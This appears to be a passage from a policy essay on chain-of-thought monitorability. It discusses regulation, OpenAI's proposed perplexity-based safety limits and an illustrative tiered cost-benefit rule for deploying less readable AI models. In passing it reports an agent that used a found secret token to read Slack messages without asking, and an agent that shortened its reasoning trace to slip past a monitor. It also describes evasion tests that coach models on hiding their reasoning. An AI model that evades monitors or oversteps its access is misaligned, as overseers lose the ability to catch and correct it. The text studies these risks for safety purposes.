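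The July 2025 version of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets no minimum monitorability score and doesn't forbid latent reasoning. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company would commit itself more firmly by putting a minimum score in its framework than by announcing one in a blog post.

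In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory US national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promises to support state legislation until Congress acts. Such requirements could include a test of monitorability, but legislators would have to add it.

### Shared thresholds and the missing number

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that combines a capability threshold with a monitorability test. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI added that the criteria for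 passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger because developers can measure it early and OpenAI has linked it to unwritten reasoning. The Free Press Journal reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

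Perplexity works less well as a limit on several companies. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki conceding that developers use different test data and that written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. If two equally capable models scored 0.72 and 0.85 because their developers tested them on different text, a common limit of 0.75 would stop only the first. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

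Neither proposal commits to a number. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters, as relayed in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), found that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The later post names monitorability as the test but gives no passing score.

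Companies have so far slowed down separately, and each can end its own pause whenever it likes. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch the decision was independent of any security incidents.

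The monitorability half of OpenAI's proposal may be easier to standardise than the perplexity half. Rivals could already run the tests that Guan and colleagues released, using the same monitor. The tests would also need some secret questions, since a developer could train on the public ones. OpenAI could use these tests as a limit without waiting for an agreement. It could publish a minimum score for releasing its own models and let outside testers check the next release against it.

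## A tiered decision rule worked through with numbers

The rule in this section compares, for each deployment, the gain from using a less readable model with the extra harm expected from it. A single minimum readability score for every use would be too strict for a coding helper in a sandbox or too lax for an agent that runs a power grid. The rule and its numbers are illustrative, not a published standard.

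### Published schemes

Published proposals cover parts of this comparison. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes explicit tiers, but they determine who may see a model's trace, not whether the model must have a readable one. The tiers are meant to balance trust and easier diagnosis of errors against misuse, running costs and the developer's intellectual property.

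*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* comes closer. It requires that a model be unable to cause a catastrophe without its trace, but it doesn't account for what the developer gains. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind propose that any developer that departs from written reasoning should have to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. That requirement also stays the same whatever the size of the gain.

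*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests that governments could refuse to buy models whose traces fall below some level of monitorability. Each buyer could then set a level for its own use. Choosing that level is hard because, according to Korbak and colleagues, it is unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety in any given domain.

### The inequality

Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in a share *p* of its tasks. All of the developer's oversight together catches a share *d*<sub>1</sub> of these cases with a readable trace and *d*<sub>0</sub> without one. A missed case costs *L*. A caught case costs *l*, which is smaller but rarely zero, because someone has to stop the agent and repair what it has already done. With the trace, the expected loss per task is

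*p* × [(1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × *L* + *d*<sub>1</sub> × *l*]

Without the trace, *d*<sub>0</sub> replaces *d*<sub>1</sub>. The difference between the two is *p* × (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>) × (*L* − *l*), so the developer should accept the less readable model only if

*G* > *p* × (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>) × (*L* − *l*) + *K*

*G* is the gain per task, in money saved or better work. *K* is the loss per task from weakened norms and fewer options, including the lost option value of a readable design.

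Developers already measure something close to the recall gap, *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>. Davies and Bearman call this measure "uplift", which is how much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone. Of the five indicators in their audit, it is the only one that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all disclose in full, though the companies' tests differ too much to compare the results directly.

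A test score needs two corrections before it can be used as *d*<sub>1</sub> or *d*<sub>0</sub>. The first is for coverage, the share of tasks on which the monitor runs. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 that covers 80% of tasks has an effective recall of 0.72.

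The other correction is for alarms that nobody acts on in time. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage reconstructed versions of the company's services while hiding the sabotage from the monitors. A highly sensitive monitor that read both the trace and the actions missed almost nothing, but OpenAI's production system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. If an agent can do damage in minutes, only alarms that page someone should count.

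### Two worked cases

Here are two invented deployments, with *K* set to zero.

| | Sandboxed coding helper | Agent that controls infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious misbehaviour, *p* | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Recall gap, *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub> | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Loss difference, *L* − *l* | $500 | $50 million |
| Added expected loss per task | $0.025 | $150 |
| Gain per task, *G* | $0.10 | $5 |

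The developer should accept the less readable coding helper, which is worth 7.5 cents more per task than the more readable one. The two would break even if *p* were four times as high. The assumed *p* of 0.1% is also realistic. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, the monitor flagged severe misaligned actions in 0.063% of Astra's tasks and 0.135% of Sol's.

Those flags came from a monitor, so some may be mistaken, and many of the flagged actions would do little damage in a sandbox. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. This would be impossible in a sandbox with no real credentials.

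A positive *K* could change the answer. If the helper does 100 million tasks a year, the developer's surplus is $7.5 million. In the earlier example of five developers, each move to opaque reasoning cost the group $15 million. At that cost, *K* would be $0.15 per task and the developer should refuse. One sandboxed helper is unlikely to weaken industry norms that much, but the same architecture in a company's main model might.

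For the infrastructure agent, the added expected loss is 30 times the gain. The agent breaks even only if *p* is

5 ÷ (0.3 × 50,000,000)

or about 1 in 3 million. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below this, the developer would need about 9 million realistic tasks without one case of serious misbehaviour. If its oversight caught only 60% of cases, it would need 15 million.

Even with a perfect monitor, a clean record over all 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation would only rule out rates above about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, the opaque infrastructure agent would add an expected loss of about $830 per task. A hard requirement for readable reasoning makes sense wherever nobody can show that *p* is low enough. No published test comes close to showing that for an agent like this one.

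The loss also has to include what other people lose. If the operator would pay only 2% of the $50 million and its customers would pay the rest, the operator's added loss would be $3 per task. It would then profit from an agent that leaves the operator and its customers a combined $145 worse off per task.

### When better alignment fails to make up for weaker monitoring

The inequality assumes that both models misbehave equally often. A developer might reply, as OpenAI did about Astra, that its less readable model is better aligned. But if *p* halves while the miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of tasks with undetected misbehaviour changes from

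*p* × 0.1 = 0.1*p*

to

0.5*p* × 0.3 = 0.15*p*

Undetected misbehaviour rises by 50%, even though the model misbehaves half as often. If *p* starts at 0.001, then over a million tasks undetected cases rise from 100 to 150 and caught cases fall from 900 to 350.

If *L* is the loss from a missed case and *l* is the loss from a caught one, the expected loss per task goes from *p* × (0.1*L* + 0.9*l*) to *p* × (0.15*L* + 0.35*l*), so this is a bad trade when *L* is more than 11 times *l*. For the coding helper, a missed case might cost $600 and a caught one $100, so the better-aligned model is the better choice. For the infrastructure agent, a caught case might cost $100,000 and a missed one about 500 times as much, so the better-aligned model is more dangerous.

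If a monitor is excellent, even a small loss of recall, such as a fall from 99% to 98%, cancels the benefit of halving *p*. If recall starts at 60%, it can fall to 20% before undetected misbehaviour becomes more common.

It also matters whether the loss of readability made the model better aligned. In Korbak and colleagues' example, process supervision both improves alignment and reduces readability, so it makes sense to weigh one effect against the other. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from its pretraining data mix to the grading in reinforcement learning. If the same improvements would have worked on a more readable model, they lower *p* for both models and give no reason to choose the less readable one.

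A claimed fall in *p* is also uncertain, because a weaker monitor finds less misbehaviour. A commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better aligned may be a warning sign. A developer who relies on better alignment should therefore calculate with the smallest improvement its evidence supports.

### Three tiers

*A Concrete Roadmap* ranks safety arguments by how hard they are to make. The easiest is inability, meaning the system couldn't cause a catastrophe. Next come control, meaning someone or something would stop it, and trustworthiness, meaning it could cause one but wouldn't. The hardest is deference, which relies on another AI system's assessment that the first one is safe.

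The first three roughly match terms in the inequality. Inability limits *L*, control raises *d*<sub>0</sub>, and trustworthiness lowers *p*. Showing that a sandbox has no network connection is much easier than showing that a model would behave well in 9 million tasks. The tiers below therefore depend on which term the developer's case relies on.

| Tier | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
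| Accept | Limits outside the model keep the possible loss small, and the inequality holds even with pessimistic estimates | Sandboxed coding helper |
| Accept with tested substitutes | The inequality holds only after other oversight tools raise *d*<sub>0</sub>, and tests confirm that they do | Refund agent with adequate tests |
| Require readability | Nobody can show that the inequality holds | Agent that controls infrastructure |

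A middle-tier example is an agent that issues refunds for an online shop. Its *p* is 0.0001, the loss difference is $20,000, and a less readable model would save $0.25 per task. If the recall gap is 0.3, the added expected loss is $0.60 per task, which exceeds the saving. The shop then adds probes and a better action monitor at a cost of $0.02 per task, which narrows the gap to 0.1. The added expected loss falls to $0.20, less than the net saving of $0.23, so the shop can accept the less readable model.

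The shop breaks even at a gap of 0.115, so the result is close enough to depend on the quality of the tests. If the shop measured the gap on 100 cases, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, the true gap could be 0.19 and the added loss $0.38. The agent should stay in the strictest tier until the shop has run a larger test.

Some early evidence suggests that substitutes can work. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in text with models that reason in hidden states, on maths and question-answering tasks. It considers monitoring the hidden states with probes and by translating them into text. The hidden reasoning was not necessarily less monitorable, depending on the task and the monitor. So a shop can't assume a probe that works on maths problems will also catch a fraudulent refund.

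### What moves a system between tiers

The quickest way to move a system to a different tier is to change what it can do. If the shop limits refunds so that the loss difference falls from $20,000 to $5,000, the added loss is $0.15 even with a recall gap of 0.3, and the agent moves to the most permissive tier without any substitutes. If the shop later lets the agent make bank transfers, the agent moves to the strictest tier the same day, even though the model hasn't changed.

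A drop in the trace's legibility or coverage scores is a reason to rerun the monitoring tests, but it isn't enough by itself to move the system to another tier. Emmons and colleagues regard these scores as only a lower bound on what monitors in general can do.

Failure in an evasion test is stronger evidence. For systems that depend on control, *A Concrete Roadmap* proposes that testers give the model every aid that fits in a prompt, including a description of the monitor, strategies for hiding its reasoning and an unmonitored space to plan in. It argues that a widely used model will probably come across such advice anyway. The same standard would suit tests of substitutes. If the model gets past them with this help, it should move to the strictest tier.

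Real incidents can provide evidence too. Redwood Research suggests taking some kinds of misbehaviour already seen in deployment and training a model to carry them out without revealing its plans in the trace. Testers would then check whether the model can also hide its plans for other kinds. If it can, a monitor's good record on known cases is a poor reason to keep the system in a permissive tier.

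A shrinking recall gap is harder to interpret because, as Davies and Bearman point out, the cause can be either better action monitors or a trace that has become too poor to help. Suppose *d*<sub>1</sub> falls from 0.9 to 0.6, while *d*<sub>0</sub> stays at 0.6. The trace now adds nothing, so under the inequality the developer has no reason to keep it, even though oversight now misses 40% of cases instead of 10%.

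The developer therefore also has to check whether the remaining loss is acceptable, whichever model it chooses. Even in the strictest tier, a readable trace is only one condition for deployment. For the infrastructure agent, missed misbehaviour costs an expected $50 per task at a recall of 0.9 and $200 at 0.6. If the agent's work is worth $100 per task, the operator should use it at a recall of 0.9 and switch it off at 0.6.

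### Unknown probabilities

In most deployments, nobody knows *p*. A developer who has several estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. A pessimistic estimate can raise this average a lot even if it is unlikely. Suppose the infrastructure developer is 90% sure that *p* is 1 in 10 million, but sees a 10% chance that training went wrong and *p* is 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 99,000, and the added expected loss is about $151 per task, almost the same as in the worked case. The developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of the optimistic figure for the added loss to fall below $5.

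If even a range for *p* would be guesswork, the developer can calculate the break-even value of *p*, then decide what evidence would show that the true value is lower. If no affordable test could show this, the system belongs in the strictest tier. This approach also makes the rule harder to manipulate, because a company that wants to release a model can't justify doing so just by assuming a tiny *p*.

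### Failures that come together

Multiplying *p* by the recall gap assumes that monitors work as well on the model's real attempts as on the test cases. A model that can choose when to misbehave may do so mainly where oversight is weak. Korbak and colleagues warn that most of the risk might come from an attacker or a misaligned model trying to evade the monitor. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace could make it shorten the trace disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape a trace-only monitor. The developer should therefore use the recall from tests where the model tries to evade detection. It should also test all its monitors together, since overlapping monitors add less than their separate scores suggest.

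Copies of a model can also fail at the same time. Suppose copies of the infrastructure agent run ten substations and all attempt something harmful at once, and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each attempt. On average it misses one, whether the misses are independent or come from a shared blind spot. But if they are independent, it will almost never miss all ten, while with a shared blind spot it misses all ten 10% of the time.

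This matters when simultaneous failures cost more than the same failures would separately. One failed substation might cost $50 million because its neighbours can cover for it, while ten at once might cost $2 billion. The expected loss is about $50 million if the misses are independent and $200 million if they share a blind spot. A developer who used $50 million in the inequality would underestimate the loss from a shared blind spot by a factor of four. The developer should use the cost of the worst failure that one blind spot could cause, and the probability of that particular failure.

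### Catastrophic losses

Very large losses make the calculation almost useless. If the infrastructure agent could cause $10 trillion of damage, a gain of $5 per task would justify the less readable model only if *p* were below about 1 in 600 billion, which no test could establish. The loss might also include deaths, which extra revenue can't compensate for.

The same arithmetic could be used to forbid almost anything. Someone could imagine the coding helper escaping its sandbox and causing the same $10 trillion of damage. With a gain of $0.10 and a recall gap of 0.05, an unreadable trace would be acceptable only if *p* were below 1 in 5 trillion, so even this harmless tool would need a readable one.

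The developer can avoid this by first checking whether the system has a plausible route to catastrophe, given its abilities, its permissions and the ways it could obtain more. If independent reviewers find none after trying to break the sandbox, the developer can use the inequality for ordinary losses. If they find one, the developer should require a readable trace, however much performance that sacrifices. If the route needs little reasoning, the developer also has to block it by other means.
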